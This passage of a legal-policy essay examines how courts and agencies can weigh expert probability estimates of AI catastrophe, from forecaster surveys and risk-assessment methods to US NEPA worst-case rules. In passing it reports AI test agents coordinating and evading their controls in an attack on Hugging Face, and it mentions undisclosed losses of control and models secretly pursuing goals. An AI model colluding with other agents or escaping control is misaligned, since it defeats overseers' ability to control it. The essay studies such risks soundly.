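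The specialists may also have been unusually worried. They rated only the risks they knew best, and some had volunteered. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20 percent completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn against combining them. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. But the researchers didn't ask the specialists to estimate that combined chance, and the same event could count under several risks.

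An agency might learn more from the change in the specialists' estimate for dangerous capabilities, which fell from 21.5 to about 12 percent when they assumed practical, affordable safeguards. That drop is an estimate of what regulation could achieve, although each specialist may have imagined different safeguards.

Courts should be especially wary of asking a chatbot for a probability estimate. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models have probably learned from published surveys and arguments by people, so treating their apparent consensus as new evidence would mean counting the same opinions twice.

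The older forecasts show how persistent the disagreement is. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and rewarded them for both accuracy and persuading each other. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI before 2100 at 0.38 percent, compared with about 3 percent for the AI experts.

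The Forecasting Research Institute then assembled 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Using an average to settle such a dispute favours one side or the other, depending on the type of average. The ordinary average of these two figures is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for numbers this far apart, is about 1.5 percent.

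A judge would do better to ask why the groups disagree. The worried participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are useful and expected large changes to come slowly. The dispute is partly about what counts as good evidence. Courts have rules on that, including the one in *Joiner*, which lets a judge exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between it and the data is too large.

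### Do the numbers mean anything?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that policymakers should not rely on these estimates at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from a reference class of millions of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from a theory of how asteroids move. They argue that extinction by AI has no reference class and no comparable theory, so the estimates depend on the judgment of forecasters, who have no track record on events of this kind.

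A track record would be hard to build even for less extreme events. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 different disasters a 1 percent chance each, and none of them happens. That result has a 37 percent chance if the forecaster is right about the risks, and a 90 percent chance if the true risks are ten times smaller. Even after 100 resolved forecasts, a court could not be confident which was true. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve soon, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* acknowledges. A record of predicting next year's elections may be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

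Forecasters have a developing record on AI capabilities, and they have sometimes been too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these seven famous mathematics problems, in November 2026. This is some evidence against the sceptics' expectation of slow change, but it does not directly show whether a more capable AI would kill anyone.

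The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that doing nothing also assumes a probability. If a safeguard costs $200 million and would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it is worth buying when the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 5,000. An agency that understands this and still refuses to require the safeguard is acting as if the risk were lower, even if it never states a number.

This reply works well when an agency is choosing a policy, but less well in a lawsuit. A judge who rules against a plaintiff for failing to meet the burden of proof has not found that the risk is below 1 in 5,000.

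Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median should not establish the size of a risk. The median can still help rebut a defendant's claim that no serious person sees any danger.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An expert who calculates a probability is really stating what it would be if the calculation were sound. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) how to include the chance that it isn't:

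P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X means that the disaster occurs, and A means that the analysis is sound. The expert reports P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the analysis is sound. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed.

Suppose a developer's expert puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then (0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.000595, or about 6 in 10,000, which is six times the expert's estimate. About 84 percent of that risk comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong.

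Both numbers in that second term are judgments. Studies of published papers can give a court a rough idea of how often scientific work is flawed. The law professor Eric Johnson reports in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021) that one study found flawed statistics in about 11 percent of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. But a court can't learn from such studies how dangerous an AI system would be if its safety analysis were wrong, and the overall risk estimate is very sensitive to that number.

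| Risk if the analysis is flawed | Overall risk, with a 5% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the flaw makes no difference) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 51 in 10,000 |

The formula is therefore useful for testing a reassuring estimate, though it is a poor way to calculate the risk itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10^40 when discussing whether its collider could create a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number by itself. An expert who gives a probability of "one in a billion" should have to explain why the risk would still be tiny if the main argument were wrong, perhaps because a second safeguard works for unrelated reasons.

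The formula has much less effect on high estimates. If an expert estimates the risk at 10 percent, and there is a 30 percent chance that the analysis is flawed and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is still about 7 percent. A plaintiff could exploit this by starting with a high number, so the court has to examine the basis for the original estimate before applying any correction.

Johnson gives the example of the flawed analysis behind Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Physicists predicted an explosion of five megatons and got fifteen, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout killed a fisherman outside the safety zone. Repeating the arithmetic would not have caught the mistaken assumption.

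When the possible harm is small, Johnson would let a court dismiss a claim even if the uncertainty is larger than the estimated risk. If the worst outcome is one death, the total danger may be low enough to ignore. He rejects that approach when millions could die, because even a small chance of error in the analysis could then matter a great deal.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

A court cannot tell from a single probability estimate whether an expert has strong evidence of a modest risk or almost no evidence at all. Lohn (2026) offers a way to separate the two in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He describes a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on how many of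 the unseen sides have stars.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while two are blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, for a total of four, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents what you don't know about the other three sides.

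An expert can divide 100 percent among evidence for an AI catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the share for the first, and Plausibility is Belief plus the share for ignorance. Lohn shows that an expert who says "25 percent" could mean very different things.

| What the expert may mean by "25 percent" | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
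| I know enough to say the odds are 1 in 4 | 25% | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| I know almost nothing, and the little I know leans against | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| I have some evidence for it and none against | 25% | 0 | 75% | 100% |

The distinction also affects how a court should combine two experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and the other 20 percent, based on independent evidence. If the rest of each estimate reflects ignorance rather than evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32 percent, because there is a 68 percent chance (0.85 × 0.80) that neither has good evidence.

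If each expert's remaining weight is evidence against a catastrophe, the result is much lower. The weight on which the experts agree is 3 percent for catastrophe (0.15 × 0.20) and 68 percent for safety (0.85 × 0.80). The other 29 percent is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's supports safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 4.2 percent for catastrophe. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent.

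These rules assume independent evidence, which AI experts rarely have. Most rely on the same incidents and published tests, so ten worried experts may provide little more evidence than one. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average and so does not count each additional expert's estimate as new evidence.

A judge could use the main idea without the mathematics by asking each expert how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, and how strong the evidence against it is. Two experts might agree that there is little direct evidence of a coming catastrophe but disagree about how much reassurance the safety tests provide. The court would then know to concentrate on the tests.

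The numbers themselves are less useful in court. Lohn concedes that experts would still be putting numbers on things they cannot know, that the methods for combining estimates can give strange results, and that forecasters have had more practice with ordinary probabilities. The law also has no rule on whether Belief or Plausibility must exceed 50 percent to satisfy the preponderance standard. Plausibility would be a dangerous choice because it is highest when nobody knows anything, so a plaintiff with almost no evidence could meet the standard by showing that a catastrophe is 99.7 percent plausible.

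### Breaking the danger into pathways

Probabilistic risk assessment makes an expert show where a number comes from. In a nuclear plant, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version for AI, which works roughly as follows:

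1. The assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, looking for hazards in each.
2. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm.
3. They place the likelihood and severity of each pathway in a broad band, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and record the evidence and assumptions behind it.
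4. They combine the results in a report card for whoever has to make the decision.

Broad probability bands reflect assessors' uncertainty better than a precise figure does, but multiplying them produces a very wide range. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the assessors put the probability of each between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. A court could not determine from that range whether the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, but it would learn which step to investigate, since narrowing the band for one step narrows the total.

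The method works less well for AI than for a reactor. Engineers know how often a valve fails, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. As Wisakanto and colleagues point out, an AI system can also fail in ways its designers never listed, and the total leaves out the risk from those failures.

Failures may also occur together. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's test agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined in. An assessor who had treated the agents as independent beforehand might have multiplied their individual chances of misbehaving and concluded that hundreds would almost never attack at once. An opposing lawyer should ask about every place in an assessment where the expert multiplied probabilities as if the events were independent.

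*Dark Speculation* (2025) divides risk assessment between two groups to reduce the risk of overlooking pathways to catastrophe. One group writes detailed scenarios of how AI could cause a catastrophe, without having to show that they are likely. Insurance underwriters then separately estimate each scenario's probability and the damage it would do. Decision-makers use the combined results.

The separation makes sense because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story may come to think it is likely. A court could copy it by having one expert describe the pathway and another estimate its probability. But underwriters usually work from records of past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. The scenarios may also mislead a judge, because extra detail tends to make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable.

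### Examining the people who assess the risk

Johnson proposes that courts spend less time examining a probability estimate and more time examining the people who produced it. He developed his method for lawsuits over dangerous scientific experiments, where the best experts often work on the experiment and the relevant theory may be one the experiment is meant to test. Judges may be unable to check the physics, but they have plenty of practice deciding whether a witness is biased or careless.

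His main example is CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In 1999, physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that CERN's might. CERN then argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, but a respected physicist questioned that theory in 2004. By 2008, CERN had a third argument, based partly on observations of dense stars called white dwarfs. The table lists what a court would examine under his method, with comparable facts about AI.

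| What to examine | At CERN | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| How new the theory is | The safety argument changed twice in nine years | No established theory predicts when a model will misbehave |
| Past errors | Four engineering reviews missed a design fault that made a magnet explode | Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four real break-ins |
| Willingness to hear bad news | A leading CERN physicist called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion" | A court could ask what happened to employees who reported dangers |
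| Independence | All five members of the safety group worked in CERN's own theory division | OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigation covered |
| Honesty | Johnson found no sign of dishonesty in the safety work | California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control |

Johnson also asks whether the experts have more to gain from the project than the people they would put at risk. In 1999, four physicists reviewed the safety of another collider, at Brookhaven in New York. They described an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as "a comfortable margin of error". This was not their best estimate, and they had other reasons to think the collider was safe. Still, American regulators often won't accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person.

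Another of his tests is to compare what experts say about their own work with what they say elsewhere. He notes that the physicist Lisa Randall dismissed the uncertainties about the collider but criticised financial experts for ignoring unlikely disasters. This test suits AI companies well. If a developer tells a court the risk of catastrophe is negligible, the judge can compare that claim with the company's warnings to investors and its chief executive's interviews.

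The method helps a judge decide whether to trust an assessment, but it does not measure the size of the risk. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, it helps estimate the chance that the analysis is flawed, but not how dangerous the system would be if it were. An expert with a conflict of interest can still be right. CERN does badly on several of these tests, yet Johnson accepts that no credible source considers a black-hole disaster likely.

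Some of the tests may also be too easy to fail. The theory behind frontier AI is always new, so a court that relied heavily on newness would distrust every developer equally and learn nothing about the model at issue. Johnson anticipates this problem, saying that general doubt about science is not enough and that defendants must be able to win. A judge should therefore look for a specific weak assumption, such as a safety argument's assumption that a monitoring technique works when nobody outside the company has tested it.

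Johnson designed these questions for people who say their own experiment is safe, but a court should also put them to those who warn of disaster. Musk's side paid Russell to testify, and some researchers who warn about AI belong to organisations that raise money to prevent the danger they describe. Neither fact shows that these experts are wrong. If the judge distrusts the experts on both sides, the tests and incident records become more important, because another expert can check them without trusting anyone's judgment about extinction.

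## The worst-case rule in US environmental review and what replaced it

From 1979 to 1986, US federal agencies that went ahead with a project despite serious gaps in their knowledge had to describe the worst plausible outcome and indicate how likely it was. A milder rule then applied until 2025. Both rules regulated how agencies handled evidence about unlikely disasters. Agencies applied them to oil tankers and weedkillers, and judges decided whether the agencies had done so properly.

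Both rules came from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. NEPA requires a federal agency to publish an impact statement, a detailed study of the effects and the alternatives, before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Congress did not specify what an agency should do when nobody knows the effects. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees NEPA, addressed this in regulations it issued in November 1978.

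### The 1978 rule

The council's provision on missing information, section 1502.22, had four steps:

1. The agency had to state that information was missing or that scientists were uncertain.
2. If the information was essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives, the agency had to obtain it, unless the overall cost was "exorbitant".
3. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important and nobody knew how to get it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
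4. If the agency then went ahead, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was.

Courts had already ruled that agencies could not skip discussing effects just because they were unknown. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit told agencies that they could not avoid forecasting by calling it a "crystal ball inquiry". The council itself added the worst-case analysis, and it later admitted that the official record did not show why.

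Guidance from 1981 gave the example of an agency that did not know how many young fish a power plant's cooling system would suck in. The agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery. It also had to describe a range of less drastic but more likely outcomes.

Under this rule, an agency could not skip studying a possible disaster just because it was unlikely. The agency reported the disaster's probability alongside its analysis, and whoever approved the project decided how much that probability mattered. The council had added the requirement to report probability because some commenters feared that readers would otherwise give remote dangers too much weight.

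### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

McChesney (1983), in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, noted that it was unclear which projects the rule covered and how broad the analysis had to be. The Fifth Circuit, the first appeals court to interpret the rule, read it as fairly demanding in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983).

The Army Corps of Engineers had issued permits for a deepwater oil port at Galveston, Texas. The port would admit supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons, more than six times the size of the average tanker already using the bay. About 98 percent of the Texas commercial fishing industry depended on fish that spent part of their lives in the bay.

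The Corps had modelled how an average spill would spread over 24 hours. It concluded that any substantial spill might be severe locally but would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The Sierra Club wanted a study of a supertanker losing its entire cargo. Both sides agreed that scientists could not model such a spill beyond the first day, and the trial judge dismissed the proposed study as guesswork.

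The Fifth Circuit ordered the Corps to do the study if it still wanted to issue the permits. The judges noted that the rule set no minimum probability, so the Corps could not leave out a disaster for being unlikely. It should, however, consider how unlikely the disaster was when deciding on the permits.

The judges also accepted that a worst-case analysis involves some speculation. It had to be based on real information, however. The Sierra Club met this requirement by showing that an expert could use known tides and currents to project the spill past the first day. The projection did not have to meet the standards for the rest of the impact statement, because its purpose was to go beyond existing knowledge.

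The ruling had two limits, both in a footnote that the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1984) later quoted. The Corps did not have to consider "phantasmagoria hypothesized without a firm basis in evidence" or disasters that the project would not make significantly more likely. Under the second limit, if a federal agency bought an AI model that millions of people already used, an opponent would have to show that the purchase itself significantly increased the danger.

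### Herbicides in the Oregon forests

The Sierra Club could at least show that a total cargo loss would be a disaster, but in two cases about herbicides, nobody knew whether the herbicides posed any danger.

The Bureau of Land Management sprayed federal forests in Oregon to kill plants that competed with timber. One of its experts admitted that scientists were unsure whether a common herbicide, 2,4-D, caused cancer. Nobody knew whether any dose was safe. The bureau argued that it did not have to analyse a worst case unless it was probable.

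In *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983), the Ninth Circuit held that an agency could not omit a worst-case analysis just because it believed the worst case was unlikely. The court also held that the Bureau of Land Management could not rely on the EPA's registration of the herbicides it sprayed in place of its own study.

The Ninth Circuit recognised that *Sigler* had involved a different kind of uncertainty. The event at issue in Galveston was unlikely but clearly harmful, and the main uncertainty was how far the damage would spread. In the Oregon case, people would certainly come into contact with the herbicides, but it was uncertain whether this would hurt them.

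Claims about AI can involve either kind of uncertainty. If AI agents running a dam might open its gates at the wrong time, engineers can predict what the flood would do, and the uncertainty is about how the agents will behave. If someone claims that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, it is unclear whether the danger exists, as it was with the herbicides.

The Ninth Circuit demanded more in the next ruling, *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984). By then the bureau had written a worst-case analysis for its forests around Eugene, and residents argued that it was inadequate. The court agreed, and said the analysis had to start by assuming that the herbicides were not safe and had to consider a range of possible events.

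The same ruling covered herbicide spraying by the Forest Service. Soon after the spraying began in 1979, people in Oregon's Five Rivers Valley reported miscarriages, birth defects and other illnesses. The Forest Service did no research of its own on these reports and concluded that the herbicides would have no significant effect. A trial judge had stopped only part of each agency's spraying, but the Ninth Circuit stopped all of it until the agencies complied with NEPA.

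In practice, the duty to write a worst-case analysis became a reason to halt work well beyond the two original programmes. In March 1984 a federal judge banned herbicide spraying in an entire Forest Service region and in the bureau's Oregon districts until the government completed a worst-case analysis, as he recounted in *Northwest Coal. for Altern. to Pesticides v. Lyng* (Leagle).

### Why agencies objected

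In its 1984 brief, the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to review the first herbicide ruling, arguing that agencies would now have to analyse every conceivable long-term effect unless they could prove it impossible. Nobody can prove that a chemical has no chance of causing cancer at any dose, so the duty would have no end. The bureau had already examined the few studies its opponents cited and decided that the studies lacked scientific credibility.

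The opponents replied that the rule already had a limit, since an agency had to analyse a worst case only if the missing information was "essential" or "important" to its decision. They agreed that frivolous possibilities did not qualify. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The council came to share many of the agencies' concerns, and in August 1985 it proposed repealing the worst-case requirement and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (1985). Its main complaint was that an analyst can always make the worst case worse by adding another variable. Suppose the chance of a tanker losing its cargo is 1 in 10,000. The spill would do more damage in the spawning season, which lasts a quarter of the year, and more still if a storm prevented the clean-up, which might happen 1 time in 100. If these events are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 4 million, and the analyst could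 still make the case worse by adding a second tanker.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, told the council that the rule had no link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty. He added that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

A probability threshold could have solved much of the problem of endless variables. The tanker analyst could have stopped once the probability of the next scenario fell below, for example, 1 in a million. The council proposed guidance with an initial probability threshold in 1983, but withdrew it the next year after some commenters warned that it would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe events. A threshold would also have been little use for the herbicides, because nobody could calculate the probability.

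Slovic's remark looks less convincing given what agencies later managed to do. They had trouble at first, and in 1985 a judge rejected one worst-case analysis because it was too technical for people to understand (Environmental Law Reporter, *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman*). But in 1988 the Ninth Circuit found the bureau's analysis for a weed-control programme sufficient (Environmental Law Reporter, *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng*).

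Another herbicide study, at issue in *Salmon River Concerned Citizens v. Robertson*, used a workable method. The analysts listed the ways workers and the public might be exposed, including spray drift, contaminated food and accidents, then calculated the risk under realistic, conservative and worst-case assumptions about exposure. Readers could see how much the estimated risk depended on those assumptions.

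### The 1986 rule and the credible-evidence test

The council received 184 comments on its proposal, most of them in favour of changing the rule. It published the final version in the Federal Register (1986) on April 25, and the new rule took effect a month later.

| Issue | 1978 rule | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | Obtain it unless the cost is exorbitant | The same |
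| The agency cannot obtain it | Include a worst-case analysis | State what is missing and why it is relevant, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods |
| Unlikely catastrophes | Include them, even if remote | Include them if the analysis has credible scientific support, is not "pure conjecture" and is within the "rule of reason" |
| Probability | The agency must indicate it | Optional, but encouraged if the data are fairly reliable |
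| Weighing the need for the project against the risk | During the study | After the study, when the agency makes its decision |

The third row contains the credible-evidence test. Its three conditions overlap, and the council defined them loosely on purpose. "Credible" meant capable of being believed, and "scientific" meant based on methodical study. The "rule of reason" was an older idea from the courts, which the council described as a way to keep common sense in regulation. Agencies had to make forecasts, but they did not have to predict what could not be foreseen.

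An agency could use theory as well as data, as long as the scientific community generally accepted the approach. It could therefore assess a catastrophe that had never happened. Like the *Frye* test for expert testimony, the general acceptance requirement could have excluded new ways of studying AI.

The council reduced that danger by requiring agencies to include "responsible opposing views". If most experts thought a risk was negligible and a credible minority disagreed, the agency had to report both positions, but could then decide for itself which was right. This suits disputes about AI fairly well, since the decision-maker learns about the disagreement without having to average the experts' estimates.

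The 1985 proposal made scientific credibility a "threshold" that a danger had to pass before an agency had any duty to discuss it. Commenters objected, and the council agreed. Under the 1986 text, missing information triggered the duty, and credibility governed only the evidence the agency used.

The final rule's wording did not fully achieve this. The duty applied only to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and an unlikely catastrophe counted as reasonably foreseeable only if credible evidence supported the analysis of it. An agency that saw no such evidence could still argue that it had nothing to disclose.

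### *Methow Valley* and the limits of NEPA

The Ninth Circuit continued to demand worst-case analyses after the repeal. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) described two such rulings that the Supreme Court had agreed to review. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the 1978 rule had only written down what NEPA already required, so the council could not remove the duty by changing its regulations.

In the main case, the Forest Service had approved a permit for a ski resort with 16 lifts on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The state's game department warned that development might reduce the local mule deer herd by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a loss of about 15 percent. The Ninth Circuit held that if the Forest Service could not get adequate information about the deer, it had to analyse the worst case.

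The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Justice Stevens wrote that earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty, but not to use a worst-case analysis to do so. The old rule "may well have expressed a permissible application of NEPA", but it was not the only one. The Court held that the new rule deserved substantial deference because the Council on Environmental Quality had changed its position for good reasons, after considerable criticism.

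The Supreme Court also stressed that NEPA does little to control an agency's final decision. The statute prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so it would have allowed the Forest Service to approve the resort even if the entire deer herd were lost. Likewise, an agency could honestly describe how an AI system might cause a catastrophe and then use the system anyway, unless another law prevented it.

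If NEPA itself did not require worst-case analysis, as the 1989 decision held, it probably did not require the exact terms of the credible-evidence test either. Both depended on a regulation that a later council could withdraw.

### Did the repeal weaken review?

Some commenters told the council that dropping the worst-case analysis would weaken environmental protection. The council called this "incorrect" and described the new approach as less sensational and more careful. It had argued in 1985 that the new rule would do more to prevent disasters like the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

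One way to test these claims is to apply the 1986 rule to the earlier cases. *Sigler* would probably be decided the same way. Everyone accepted that a supertanker could lose its cargo, there were data on tides and currents, and the council described its proposal as consistent with that ruling.

The herbicide cases might well be decided differently under the replacement rule. The bureau would have had to summarise any credible studies linking its herbicides to cancer, but it had already decided that the studies its opponents cited were not credible. It would not have had to assume that the herbicides were unsafe. The repeal therefore made a large difference to how agencies must treat dangers that may not exist, but little difference for known, rare accidents.

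The critics have a strong argument about the second group. The agency that wants to go ahead also decides, at least initially, whether the evidence of danger is credible. If nobody has looked for the danger, there will be little evidence to summarise. The Forest Service had done no research on the illnesses in the Five Rivers Valley, so its inaction could have helped its case under the new rule. The 1986 rule kept the duty to obtain essential information when the cost was reasonable. That duty is the best answer to this problem, but only if courts enforce it.

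The council's defenders also have a strong argument that an analysis that assumes a herbicide causes cancer cannot show whether it does, because the result will be alarming either way. Likewise, an impact statement that assumed an AI model would try to escape might describe very well what an escaped model could do, but it would give the reader no evidence about whether this model would try.

The 1986 rule made stating a probability optional, which is the hardest of its changes to defend. An agency could describe a catastrophe without indicating whether its chance was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. The council worried that a rare disaster could distort the whole decision, but stating how unlikely the disaster was would seem to be the natural remedy. The council reasonably wanted to avoid unreliable numbers, but it could have required agencies to give a broad range and explain the evidence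 behind it.

There is little evidence on whether either rule led to better decisions. Meisner (1986), in *Analysis of a Worst Case Oil Spill Requirement for a Galveston, Texas*, concluded that the Corps would have done better economically and environmentally if it had included the worst-case analysis from the start. This helps answer the complaint about wasted effort, since years of litigation can cost more than a study. But it is a judgment about one port, made after the Corps had lost in court.

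### The withdrawal of the regulations

The credible-evidence test lasted almost four decades. In 2020 the council renumbered the provision and required agencies to obtain essential information unless the cost was "unreasonable" rather than "exorbitant", which made it easier for them to justify going without it. The council kept the sentence about unlikely catastrophes.

Congress amended NEPA in 2023 through the Fiscal Responsibility Act. Impact statements must now cover "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects", a phrase that had appeared in regulations and court decisions but not in this part of the statute. Agencies must use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of their analysis. Statements are limited to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and agencies normally have two years to finish them.

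The amendments also include a weaker version of the old duty to obtain missing information. When an agency decides what level of review a project needs, it has to do new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are "not unreasonable". Congress did not include the council's sentence about low-probability catastrophes.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order under which the council had issued binding rules. The council concluded that it no longer had authority for its NEPA regulations and removed them all, effective April 11, 2025. It finalized the removal in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures.

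In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a federal board's approval of an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit found it inadequate because the board had not fully examined the extra oil drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere.

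All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects that it did not regulate, such as new wells and refineries. It also held that courts must defer to an agency's choices about the scope of its analysis, as long as they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". A flaw in a statement does not automatically justify cancelling the project's approval.

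### What binds an agency now

An agency facing an uncertain danger today must follow the amended statute and its own procedures, and must be able to explain its choices rationally if sued. No government-wide rule requires it to analyse unlikely catastrophes that have credible scientific support. An agency can adopt the 1986 test in its own procedures, and a court might then hold it to that test. In *Sigler*, the 1978 rule did not strictly apply to the Corps, but the judges reviewed the Corps's work under that rule because the Corps had announced that it was following it.

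Whether the statute alone covers unlikely catastrophes depends on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. A challenger could argue that Congress chose a phrase that, under the council's rule on missing information, had included such events for 37 years. The agency could reply that the council had defined the phrase that way only "for the purposes of this section", and that Congress did not put that definition in the statute.

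When Congress passed the amendments, the council's general definition covered effects likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would consider them. That definition does not settle whether an unlikely catastrophe counts, because a prudent person may well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death but ignore the same chance of a minor spill. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what the statutory phrase means, then defer under *Seven County* to the agency's reasonable view of whether a particular danger fits.

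The table compares the three periods using a hypothetical case. A federal agency wants AI agents to control part of a regional power grid, and opponents say the agents might cause a blackout that kills thousands of people.

| Law in force | What the agency would have to write |
|---|---|
| 1978 rule | If essential information was unavailable, a description of the deadliest plausible blackout and how likely it was, even if the agency thought it very unlikely |
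| 1986 rule | What nobody knows about the agents, the credible evidence on both sides, and an evaluation of the blackout by accepted engineering methods, with no duty to give a probability |
| Law since the withdrawal | An analysis of the blackout if it is reasonably foreseeable, in whatever depth the agency can reasonably defend |

Under the 1986 rule, the evidence would have included the attack on Hugging Face, the UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, and the models that never attacked in the same experiments. That would probably have been enough to require some discussion of agents evading their controls. The opponents would have needed separate evidence about the grid, such as records of past blackouts and of attacks by human hackers.

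The opponents would have had much more difficulty getting the review to include a claim that the same agents might cause human extinction. They could have cited published theories and worried experts, but the agency could have answered that no generally accepted method connects control of a regional grid to human extinction. Current law gives the agency even more room to leave the claim out.

### AI decisions under NEPA

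No federal AI decision appears to have gone through NEPA review for catastrophic risk, mainly because private companies develop the most capable models and NEPA applies only to major actions by federal agencies. A lawsuit over CERN's particle collider failed partly for a similar reason. In 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii held that the United States had paid too small a share of the collider's cost, and had too little control over it, to make it a major federal action.

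Frontier AI is most likely to come under NEPA through data centres, which sometimes need federal land, permits or money. But agencies study a data centre's effects on electricity, water and air, and a July 2025 executive order directed them to speed up those reviews. An agency that did not want to go further could also cite *Seven County* to argue that a company's later training of models in the building is a separate activity that the agency does not regulate, like the oil wells at the end of the railway in that case.

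That argument would be weaker if the agency itself were going to use the model. A federal decision to let AI agents run dams or parts of the grid would be the agency's own action, and a failure could flood land or cut power to hospitals. Opponents would still have to show that the decision was closely connected to a change in the physical environment, as the Supreme Court required in a 1983 nuclear case. A flood would meet that requirement much more easily than a general fear of advanced AI.

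## Deciding which rare accidents are too unlikely to analyse

The White House council that wrote the worst-case rule proposed a probability threshold for unlikely disasters and then withdrew it. Nuclear regulators have used such thresholds for about half a century. They do not treat an accident as "credible" if its estimated probability is below the threshold, so the plant does not have to withstand it and nobody has to estimate how many people it would hurt.

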